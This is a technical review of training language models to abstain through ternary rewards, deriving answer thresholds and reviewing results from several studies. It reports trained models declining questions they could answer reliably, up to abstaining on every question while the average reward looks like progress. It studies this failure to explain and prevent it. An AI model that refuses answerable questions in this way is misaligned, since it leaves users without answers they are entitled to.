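Abstaining is worthwhile when its reward exceeds the expected reward of answering. The answer threshold is the probability of being correct above which answering has the higher expected reward. A developer who chooses the rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions therefore also chooses how sure the model should be before it answers.

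### Deriving the threshold

Let c, a and w be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct.

1. Answering earns p × c + (1 − p) × w on average, and abstaining always earns a.
2. Answering is better when p × c + (1 − p) × w > a.
3. Subtracting w from both sides gives p × (c − w) > a − w.
4. Answering is therefore better when

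p > (a − w) ÷ (c − w)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, and it is the same fraction that GRPO leaves intact when it normalizes a three-valued reward.

With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, the threshold is (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is 0.2, so it should answer. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so it should abstain. Raising the error penalty λ from 1 to 4.5 moves the threshold to 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.82. Even a model with an 80% chance of being right should then abstain, because the expected reward for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1.

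When an abstention earns 0 and a correct answer earns 1, the formula simplifies to λ ÷ (1 + λ). The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Such a system should reject an input when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. Relative to a correct answer, the penalty here is 1 point for an abstention and 1 + λ for an error. The model should therefore abstain when its chance of error exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + λ), which is the same as its chance of being correct falling below λ ÷ (1 + λ).

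| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 0.91 |

The formula also works for options whose outcome is uncertain, with a as the option's expected reward. Suppose correct and wrong answers earn +1 and −1, and the model can ask an expert who is right 90% of the time, but asking deducts 0.1 from the reward. Asking earns 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average, so the model should answer by itself only if its confidence is above 85%. The formula assumes that the reward for an option is the same on every question. This doesn't hold when developers reward abstaining only on questions labeled unanswerable, as *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does for questions about dates and periods.

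More precisely, p is the probability that the grader accepts the answer, and a strict grader can push it below the threshold on questions the model can answer correctly. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so with a threshold of 0.25 or less, abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing.

Under the counting rule from the previous section, training encourages abstaining when the share of correct attempts in a group of rollouts is below the same threshold, λ ÷ (1 + λ). This share estimates p from only a handful of attempts. If the true p is 60%, λ is 1 and four rollouts attempt an answer, wrong answers outnumber correct ones in 18% of groups, and training then encourages abstaining on a question the model should answer. These errors average out over many groups, but the model learns slowly when p is near the threshold because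 the average advantage is small.

### Three rewards against two

The most detailed comparison of ternary and binary rewards comes from Wei and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and used a language model to grade the answers. They tested both models on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents. NaturalQuestions asks for single facts, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several. Under the binary reward, a correct answer earned +1 and any other response earned −1. Their main score, "truthfulness", is correct answers minus wrong answers.

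These are the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval. R-Tuning is supervised training in which the target answer is "I don't know" for any question that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
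| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Compared with prompting, the ternary reward cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised accuracy. Reinforcement learning with the binary reward raised accuracy more, so the binary model is the better baseline for measuring how many correct answers are lost to abstaining. Relative to that baseline, the ternary model abstained on about 24 more questions per hundred, with roughly 4 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.5, extra abstentions raise the average reward if fewer than half of them replace correct answers, and here about 15% did.

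The ternary reward reduced accuracy more on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 62.9% with the binary reward to 52.3% with the ternary one. On MuSiQue, it fell from 26.1% to 15.0%, a loss of about two-fifths of the correct answers, but wrong answers also fell, from 73.7% to 15.9%.

Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model having a better sense of what it knows. On CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary model answered nearly all of them wrongly. However, abstaining is always the right choice on questions selected this way, so the test cannot show whether the model abstains too often. GSM8K, a set of school math word problems not used in training, provides better evidence. The ternary model abstained on only 2.7% of these problems and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than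 before training. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of them.

They also trained Llama with two other abstention rewards, keeping +1 and −1 for correct and wrong answers:

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that an abstention reward of 0 gives the best balance because it produces the highest truthfulness score. But that score also counts an abstention as 0, so it measures exactly what a reward of 0 trains for. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth in use.

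More elaborate rewards did not beat the plain ternary reward, which reached a truthfulness of 37.2. One variant gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. It raised the binary reward's truthfulness from 20.8 to 27.4 but lowered the ternary reward's to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suspect the list of failed questions went out of date as the model learned. Three ways of adding a reward for good reasoning left truthfulness between 35.6 and 37.0. The choice of grader had a much larger effect. With a simple rule-based grader, the trained model declined 96% of the questions and got none right. A likely reason is that the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which pushed the chance of a reward below the threshold.

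### Varying the error penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) kept the abstention reward at 0 and varied the error penalty, training a separate model for each value with Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of four-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| Penalty | Threshold | MATH: correct | wrong | abstained | MedMCQA: correct | wrong | abstained |
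|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |

At a penalty of 5, the mathematics model abstained on 13% of problems and the medical model on 93%. The threshold is 0.83 for both, but the mathematics model's chance of being right is usually above it, while the medical model's rarely is. The difference is therefore not a sign that training failed in one case. At a penalty of 10, which raises the threshold to 0.91, the mathematics model abstained on 34% of problems and the medical model on more than 99%.

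Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights & Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which of five to seven characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Even a penalty of 1 reduced errors from about 15% to below 2%. The model trained with that penalty abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. At a penalty of 20, training collapsed and the model abstained on every puzzle.

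To test whether the models declined the right questions, the researchers gave those questions to the model trained without a penalty. On MATH, it solved 88.5% of all problems but only 33.6% of those that the penalty-1 model declined, so the abstentions were far from random. It solved 75.2% of the problems that the penalty-10 model declined. The penalty-10 model would probably have been right on most of these too, but answering them all would still have lost points because each error carried a ten-point penalty.

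### Varying the abstention reward

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept +1 and −1 for correct and wrong answers and changed the abstention reward. They trained two models on MedMCQA with GRPO:

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct | wrong | abstained | Qwen3-4B: correct | wrong | abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
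| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by about ten points, but the larger movements still fit the formula. At a reward of −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of a lucky guess among four choices, and neither model abstained. Granite's sudden change between −0.25 and 0 fits too. Before training, it got about 45% of the questions right when it could abstain. If a model cannot tell which questions it is likely to get right, its best estimate for every question is its average accuracy, so Granite should answer everything when the threshold is 0.375 and nothing when it is 0.5. Qwen3-4B started at about 65%, and its abstentions rose most when the threshold reached that level.

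On MATH, changing the reward was not enough, because Granite almost never abstained before training and so had almost no abstentions to reinforce. With an abstention reward of −0.25, it ended at 66% correct, 34% wrong and no abstentions. Jha and colleagues therefore first taught it to abstain through supervised training, with a random 30% of the correct answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the errors for a loss of about ten points in accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model. Compared with the model trained only with reinforcement learning, accuracy was 31 points lower and the error rate was 8 points lower.

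In another version, they replaced the answers to the questions that Granite had got wrong. After this training the model abstained on about 60% of questions, and the reinforcement learning that followed gave these results on MATH:

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0.025 | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
| −0.75 | 0.125 | 29.0% | 58.6% | 12.4% |
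| −0.5 | 0.25 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% |

The abstention rate rises with the reward for abstaining, but accuracy is far below the untrained model's 46% even where the reward barely favors abstaining. The supervised step appears to have damaged the model's ability to solve problems, as Jha and colleagues suspect. On MedMCQA, the same procedure produced a model whose abstention rate barely changed with the reward, staying between 4% and 8% at every value from −0.5 to 0.1.

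### Putting the risk level in the prompt

A fixed reward trains one threshold into the model, but an error harms some users more than others. It would be more convenient to have one model that adjusts its threshold to the severity of an error, as stated in the prompt.

Prompting alone had little effect on the models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the option to abstain and announced penalties from 1 to 100 points. On 1,273 medical questions, none of the models abstained at any penalty. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 5% of questions without a penalty and on 21% at a penalty of 100. All 11 models have since been superseded. *I-CALM* (2026) uses a more elaborate prompt, without training the model. The prompt states payoffs, tells the model to be humble and truthful, and asks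 for its confidence.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on prompts that contain a threshold t. They instructed the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded t, because a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is 4 points when t = 0.8. Putting these rewards into the formula gives a threshold of t.

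Pan and colleagues describe the method with a reward of 2t − 1 for abstaining, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This sets the same threshold, because (2t − 1 + 1) ÷ 2 = t. It also keeps every reward between −1 and +1, whereas in the other version a wrong answer at t = 0.95 loses 19 points. PPO, which Wu and colleagues used by default, does not cancel the scale of the rewards, so with penalties that large, questions with a high t could dominate the updates.

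*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that the model did not learn to behave differently at different values of t, and presents its own method for training models to do so. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success on MATH. They drew the penalty for each problem at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and included it in the prompt. The trained model abstained more often as the penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

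Their explanation is that a model can do fairly well by ignoring the penalty. Its expected reward is then the same as under a constant penalty of 3.6, the average, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.78. The model has to learn to solve problems and to abstain at about the right rate before it can gain more by using the penalty. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6 did indeed do slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties.

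### Abstaining part-way through reasoning

So far, p has been a single number for each question. When a model reasons at length, p changes as the model writes, and a hopeless attempt may become recognizable long before it ends. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when to stop. In its setup, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the threshold equals the abstention reward.

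At every token the model can either abstain or continue. If it abstains with probability q, its expected reward is q × (abstention reward) + (1 − q) × (expected reward of continuing). This is linear in q, so it is always maximized at q = 0 or q = 1. The model should abstain if the expected reward of continuing is less than the abstention reward, and continue otherwise.

The value of continuing depends on whether the model will abstain later. Davidov and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using the value of continuing with no later option to abstain. With these rewards, that value is the probability that the finished answer will be correct. They prove that if this probability is known exactly, the rule's expected reward is never lower than that of always finishing, or of deciding whether to abstain only once, before the model starts to write.

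The rule is not always optimal, because it ignores the benefit of waiting. Suppose the abstention reward is 0.5 and the current chance of success is 40%. The next step is equally likely to reveal that the approach works, raising the chance to 80%, or that it fails, lowering it to zero. Under the rule, the model abstains at once and earns 0.5. If it took one more step before deciding, it would earn 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Davidov and colleagues account for this loss when they compare the rule with policies that decide at a fixed later point. They prove the rule optimal only for a model that already answers as well as possible, and real models do not meet that condition.

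In their experiments, they collected complete responses and trained a small network to predict, from the language model's internal state at each token, whether the final answer would be correct. They did not retrain the language models. They tested the network with Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table gives the system's accuracy on the OlympiadBench problems it answers when it abstains on 90% of the set.

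| Model | Never abstaining | Best fixed-point method | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 43% | 75% | 91% |

On average, the system stopped within the first half of the response. A predictor trained on GSM8K did nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench, which suggests that it detects more than the features of one dataset. In these tests, the researchers chose the cutoff to produce a given rate of abstention, so the predictor only had to rank responses correctly. A developer who wants to set the abstention reward directly needs accurate probabilities, and the researchers found that the predictor's estimates had to be corrected for that use.

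### Whether trained models reach the threshold

The ideal model would answer every question on which its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain on the rest. A model can have high accuracy on the questions it answers without doing this, so questions close to the threshold are more informative.

We can roughly test the threshold using results from Mohamadi and colleagues. If a model answers a question when the penalty is 2 but not when it is 5, its chance of being right should be between 67% and 83%. We can estimate the accuracy of these extra answers from the differences in the rates of correct and wrong answers between the two penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested the MedMCQA models on a second medical dataset, MedQA, without further training.

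| Penalties compared | Accuracy the thresholds imply | MATH | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | below 50% | 14% | 39% | 40% |
| 1 and 2 | 50–67% | 90% | 49% | 48% |
| 2 and 5 | 67–83% | 83% | 69% | 69% |
| 5 and 10 | 83–91% | 88% | n/a | n/a |

All but one of the estimates are within the implied range or at most two points outside it. The exception, 90% on MATH, is based on a difference of only two problems in a hundred. On average, these models came close to the threshold. The test is rough because each penalty was used in a separate training run, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

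Results on individual puzzles show that a model can decline when it should answer. Mohamadi and colleagues list five Knights & Knaves puzzles that the model trained without a penalty usually solved and the penalty-10 model mostly declined. On two of them, the no-penalty model was right 86% and 88% of the time, below the 0.91 threshold, so declining was correct. On the other three, the no-penalty model was right at least 98% of the time, so the penalty-10 model should have answered, but it declined 69% to 78% of its attempts.

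When Jha and colleagues lowered the abstention reward for Qwen3-4B from 0.3 to 0, the model answered more questions, as the threshold predicts. However, only about 32% of the extra answers were correct, while the thresholds imply 50% to 65%. The small test set makes this estimate uncertain. On MedMCQA, the Granite model that first went through supervised training on its own errors did not respond to the reward at all. With an abstention reward of 0.1, it got 46% of questions right and 49% wrong, and would have earned more by abstaining on every question.

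Thresholds also transfer imperfectly to new kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, where their ternary models were right on well over half of the questions they answered. On MuSiQue, both models gave more wrong answers than correct ones, with and without retrieval. Llama without retrieval got 8% of the questions right and 16% wrong, so only a third of its answers were correct. Yet the reward it was trained with favors answering only when the probability of being correct is above one half.

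## Why training can make a model abstain on everything

A ternary reward favors abstaining only on questions below the answer threshold. But in some training runs, the model starts abstaining on questions it could answer reliably, and in the worst cases it abstains on every question. Every rollout then earns 0, so the reward no longer changes the model.

### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this outcome the "abstention trap". In a pilot study, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions using GRPO, with eight rollouts per question and a KL penalty weight of 0.001. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. With a binary reward, abstentions soon vanished and accuracy rose steadily. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, abstentions climbed rapidly early in training while accuracy fell.

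To find the cause, they sampled eight responses per question from Llama and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. They set aside the groups of eight that teach the model nothing about abstaining, which are those with only one kind of response and those with only correct and wrong answers. Most of the remaining groups contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers.

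Abstaining always has a positive advantage in such a group, and under GRPO the advantage is largest when abstentions are rare. A single abstention alongside seven wrong answers gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. The untrained Llama abstained on only 6% of NaturalQuestions, so its abstentions would often have been alone in their group. This helps explain why the rise was so fast.

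Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. Accuracy dropped early under the ternary reward in all three runs, and with a batch size of 64 the model soon abstained on every question. They did not investigate why the smallest batch did worst. Smaller batches make each update noisier and require more updates per pass through the data, and either could be the cause.

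The pilot study does not explain why the model also stops answering questions it knows. Groups with no correct answer come mostly from questions the model does not know, where abstaining is the right choice, so the number of these groups explains only why abstention rises on hard questions.

### Why the KL penalty does not pull the model back

Che and colleagues offer an explanation for the spread. They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate with a score v, and the model answers with probability

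p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

This is the sigmoid function. The model answers half the time at a score of 0, 88% of the time at a score of 2, and 0.7% of the time at a score of −5. The curve's slope is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of answering, so it is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

1. Let q be the chance that an answer is correct. Answering earns m = q − λ × (1 − q) on average, where λ is the error penalty, and abstaining earns 0.
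2. The expected reward is p × m. Its gradient with respect to the score is p × (1 − p) × m.
3. The KL penalty for moving from the starting score v₀ to v has the gradient p × (1 − p) × (v − v₀).
4. If the KL penalty has weight β, the total force on the score is

p × (1 − p) × [m − β × (v − v₀)]

The factor p × (1 − p) multiplies both the reward term and the KL penalty term, so both shrink toward zero as answering becomes rare.

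For example, suppose the model gets a question right 30% of the time, the error penalty is 4.5, the starting score is 2 and the KL weight is 0.01. Answering then earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 4.5 = −2.85 on average.

| Score | Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.71 | +0.005 |
| −5 | 0.7% | −0.019 | +0.0005 |
| −10 | 0.005% | −0.00013 | +0.000005 |

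The KL pull would balance the push toward abstention only at a score of −283, where the model would in practice never answer.

The model can also get stuck on the flat part of the curve for questions it knows. If it has a 95% chance of being right, answering earns 0.725 on average, so the reward should push the score up. But at a score of −10 that push is only 0.00003, so once something has driven the score that low, the reward can barely raise it again.

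A KL penalty may not stop a model from learning to abstain on everything, though developers often assume it keeps the model close to its starting behavior. If a model starts out answering 88% of the time and abstaining the other 12%, the KL divergence for complete abstention is log(1 ÷ 0.12), or about 2.1. At a KL weight of 0.01, the resulting penalty lowers the reward by only about 0.02 points. Using a mathematical model that they calibrated to published benchmark results, Che and colleagues calculate that complete abstention scores higher than the starting policy at any KL weight below 0.116. They give typical weights as 0.001 to 0.05.

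An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied, fades in the same way. The reverse KL divergence, which standard training does not use, does not fade. It averages over the starting model's responses instead of the trained model's, so it grows without limit as the trained model stops doing something the starting model did often. According to the analysis, it would hold the answer rate at a level roughly proportional to its weight.

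### Three conditions for the collapse

A vanishing gradient can keep the model from recovering, but something must first lower the score on questions it can answer. Che and colleagues identify three conditions for this drop and show that, in the class of models they analyze, removing any one prevents the collapse.

- **Answering everything loses reward on average.** The model's average chance of being right across the training questions is below the answer threshold, λ ÷ (1 + λ).
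- **Questions share a bounded readout.** The model computes a number between 0 and 1 for each question, then scales and shifts it with parameters that all questions have in common. The result is the score v.
- **Abstention is a discrete action.** During training the model either answers or abstains, and abstaining always earns the same reward. A later section covers their alternative, in which the model answers every question and reports its confidence.

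Suppose that half of the questions are familiar, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are unfamiliar, with a 20% chance.

| Error penalty | Answering a familiar question | Answering an unfamiliar question | Answering everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| 4.5 | +0.45 | −3.40 | −1.48 |

With a penalty of 4.5, the best policy is still to answer the familiar half. But the same shift applies to all questions, and the unfamiliar ones lower it more than seven times as strongly as the familiar ones raise it. The scaling could separate the two halves, but it grows slowly while the shared shift falls quickly. With a penalty of 1, answering everything earns a small positive reward, and the average-loss condition does not hold.

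If every question had its own score, unfamiliar questions could not affect familiar ones. Each score would settle at v₀ + m ÷ β. When β is small, this value is positive if answering is worthwhile and negative if it isn't.

Che and colleagues simulated the two-type example with signals that varied in how well they distinguished familiar from unfamiliar questions. With the strongest signal and a penalty of 4.5, the best policy would answer 47% of the questions, but the trained policy answered none at the end of the simulation. It did no better with weaker signals. Lowering the penalty to 1 prevented the collapse. In another run, they kept the penalty at 4.5 but removed the bound on the readout, and the policy recovered fully by about the end of the same period.

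### Rising reward, falling coverage

A developer who watches only the average reward may not notice the collapse into abstention. If a model that answers every question loses 1.48 points per question on average, one that answers a random half loses 0.74, and one that never answers loses nothing. The average reward therefore rises toward zero as coverage falls, which looks like successful learning.

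The speed follows from the force on the score. With one shared score and a negligible KL pull:

1. When p is small, the slope p × (1 − p) is close to p, so the score falls at a rate of |m| × p.
2. A small p changes in proportion to itself when the score changes, so p falls at a rate of |m| × p².
3. The solution is p ≈ 1 ÷ (|m| × t), where t is training time.
4. The average reward is m × p, or about −1 ÷ t.

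The last line does not contain the error penalty. A harsher penalty makes the model answer less often, but the late part of the reward curve looks the same. The full analysis, in which questions differ, gives almost the same result. The average loss shrinks at least as fast as 1 ÷ t, and at most a logarithmic factor faster.

An average reward that levels off just below zero is therefore a warning sign. In the simulation with the strongest signal, the best policy would have earned about +0.2 per question. Either tracking coverage separately or forcing the model to answer some of the questions it declines would reveal the problem.

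In theory, the model eventually stops abstaining on everything. The few answers it still gives earn more reward on familiar questions, so the readout slowly learns to favor answering those questions. In the main simulation, the average reward became positive after about 11,500 units of time, and answering became the policy's preferred action again on at least some questions between 30,000 and 50,000 units. This recovery time grows exponentially with how far the readout must separate familiar from unfamiliar questions, so a training run can easily end before the model recovers.

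### How GRPO replaces the error penalty with one

The law above applies to plain policy gradients and to mean baselines such as RLOO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes both the speed of the collapse and the threshold.

As long as groups still contain several answers, that standard deviation shrinks with the square root of p. Dividing by it partly offsets the vanishing slope, so the score falls faster than under a mean baseline. The average loss then shrinks like 1/t² instead of 1/t.

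Once p is well below 1 ÷ G, where G is the group size, a group rarely contains more than one answer. A group with one answer and G − 1 abstentions has only two different rewards, and GRPO cancels the size of the gap between them, as shown earlier. The answer makes up 1 ÷ G of the group, so the formula for two-reward groups gives it an advantage of +√(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of the error penalty.

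The answer's expected advantage is (2q − 1) × √(G − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. Che and colleagues call this an effective penalty of one, because a penalty of one would set the threshold at 0.5.

The table applies this to a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, in groups of eight with a single answer.

| Error penalty | Designed threshold | Expected reward for answering | Expected advantage, mean baseline | Expected advantage, GRPO |
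|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.35 | +1.06 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | −0.65 | −0.57 | +1.06 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.00 | −1.75 | +1.06 |

With a penalty of 4.5, GRPO encourages answering questions with q between 0.5 and 0.82, although the developer chose that penalty to discourage those answers. A penalty below one has the opposite problem. With a penalty of 0.25, the designed threshold is 0.2, but GRPO discourages rare answers unless they are right more than half the time.

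When answers are common, GRPO distorts the size of the update but keeps the designed threshold. On a question with q between 0.5 and 0.82, it therefore lowers the answer rate while answers are common and raises it once they are rare. If each question has its own score, the rate settles on the order of 1/G, where G is the group size. Enlarging the groups from 8 to 64 would therefore make the model answer these questions much less often, even with the same reward.

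With a penalty above one, this distortion can halt a collapse. If all questions share one score, then once answers are rare, they keep declining only if average accuracy is below 50%, which is a stricter condition than being below the designed threshold. However, the model then again answers questions on which it loses reward.

Che and colleagues tested these predictions on a four-parameter gate that took its input from a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used penalties of 1, 4 and 9 and group sizes of 64 and 256. When answers were rare, the push under GRPO was the same for every penalty. The answer rate at which GRPO's behavior changed differed between group sizes by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4. They did not train a full language model with GRPO, and their analysis omits clipping, length normalization and the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation.

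### Why discarding equal-reward groups does not help

When the model answers with probability 0.001, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions and produce no update. Dynamic sampling replaces these groups with ones that do produce an update, but this may not restore the missing training signal.

The filter increases the number of useful groups in each optimizer step but doesn't change how each group affects the model. At this answer rate, the program must sample about 125 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, to find one that contains an answer. If that answer is more likely to be wrong than right, the group pushes the model further toward abstaining, as it would without the filter. Because each optimizer step now contains many such groups, the model collapses in fewer steps, but not in fewer rollouts.

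The filter also weakens the KL penalty. Training applies the penalty once per step, and each step now uses about 125 times as many rollouts, so the penalty's effect per rollout falls by that factor. In practice, programs cap the number of extra samples, and training stalls when they reach the cap. Che and colleagues reached it at the first step because, on many of their questions, the model initially answered nearly every time or abstained nearly every time.

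This result covers only filters that remove groups with equal rewards. DAPO's literal rule also removes groups that have no correct answer. When answers are rare, that rule would discard a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions but keep a group with one correct answer and seven abstentions. The remaining groups would push the model toward answering, even on questions it usually gets wrong. So the literal rule could prevent this kind of collapse, but it would also encourage guessing.

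### The collapse in a trained language model

Che and colleagues tested for the collapse in full language models by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They updated all the model's parameters and used RLOO, which rules out GRPO's distortion. The error penalty was 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.82.

The researchers chose the training questions to meet the average-loss condition. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on four fifths of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Its first token had to be one of two, either starting an answer or ending the response as an abstention, so the researchers could compute the model's exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples.

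The researchers followed 500 other questions that the model knew well. Before training, the median probability of answering them was 1.000. After ten steps it was between 0.004 and 0.008 in the three runs, and by step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. The model still knew the answers. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. They drew 256 forced answers per question at each check and found that, in every run, at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed reliably above the threshold.

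Updates from difficult questions had stopped the model from answering questions it knew. A control experiment used the same questions and random numbers and kept the KL penalty on the difficult questions, but set their reward advantages to zero. The median probability of answering the well-known questions then stayed at 1.000 in all three runs.

The gradients also matched the prediction. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control's reward gradient had a norm of 108. The control shows that abstention spreads between questions through the model's shared parameters, but it does not test the theory's claim that a bounded readout is the reason.

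Errors in the automatic grading do not explain the result. The researchers checked 3,600 answers by hand and found that the grading program had marked some correct ones wrong, mostly on hard questions. After correction, average accuracy on the training mixture was about 46%, still far below 82%. A model that answered every question would have lost about two points on each, on average.

A single run with Qwen2.5-7B went differently. Offered the option to abstain, the model at first answered only about half of the questions it knew. It collapsed within ten steps, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and the median ended at 1.0. The average was only 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could answer. In the control run, which started from the same point, the median rose to 0.93 within ten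 steps and then to 1.0. The late recovery fits the predicted escape, but one run is not enough to tell how long escape usually takes.

Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and all the questions were short and factual. The two-token choice is also unusual, and Che and colleagues did not test free-form refusals, in which a model may reason first and decline at any point. Their proof does not cover ordinary language models, because these use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. The experiments are therefore the only evidence that the collapse can occur in such models.

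### Why the same reward succeeded elsewhere

Wei and colleagues trained with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and did not report a collapse with their standard grader. Gao and colleagues used the same rewards as a baseline for their own method, and their models abstained far more often. The table compares results on NaturalQuestions without retrieved documents. The abstention rates for Wei and colleagues' models are calculated from their rates of correct and wrong answers.

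| Model | Trained by | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wei and colleagues | 23.5% | 25.0% | 51.5% | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gao and colleagues | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Wei and colleagues | 43.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gao and colleagues | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23 |

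Both of Gao and colleagues' models earn a higher reward, measured as correct minus wrong answers, than the models the same researchers trained with a binary reward, even though an abstention rate of 83% looks like a near-collapse. The binary models answered everything. On the extra questions they answered, about 30% of Qwen's answers and 40% of Llama's were correct. Answering earns more than abstaining only when accuracy is above 50%, so the additional abstentions raised the average reward. The abstaining models may still have declined individual questions that they would usually have answered correctly.

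The run that reached 100% abstention is a clearer failure. Its reward was exactly 0, while both ternary models in the same study's table had positive rewards.

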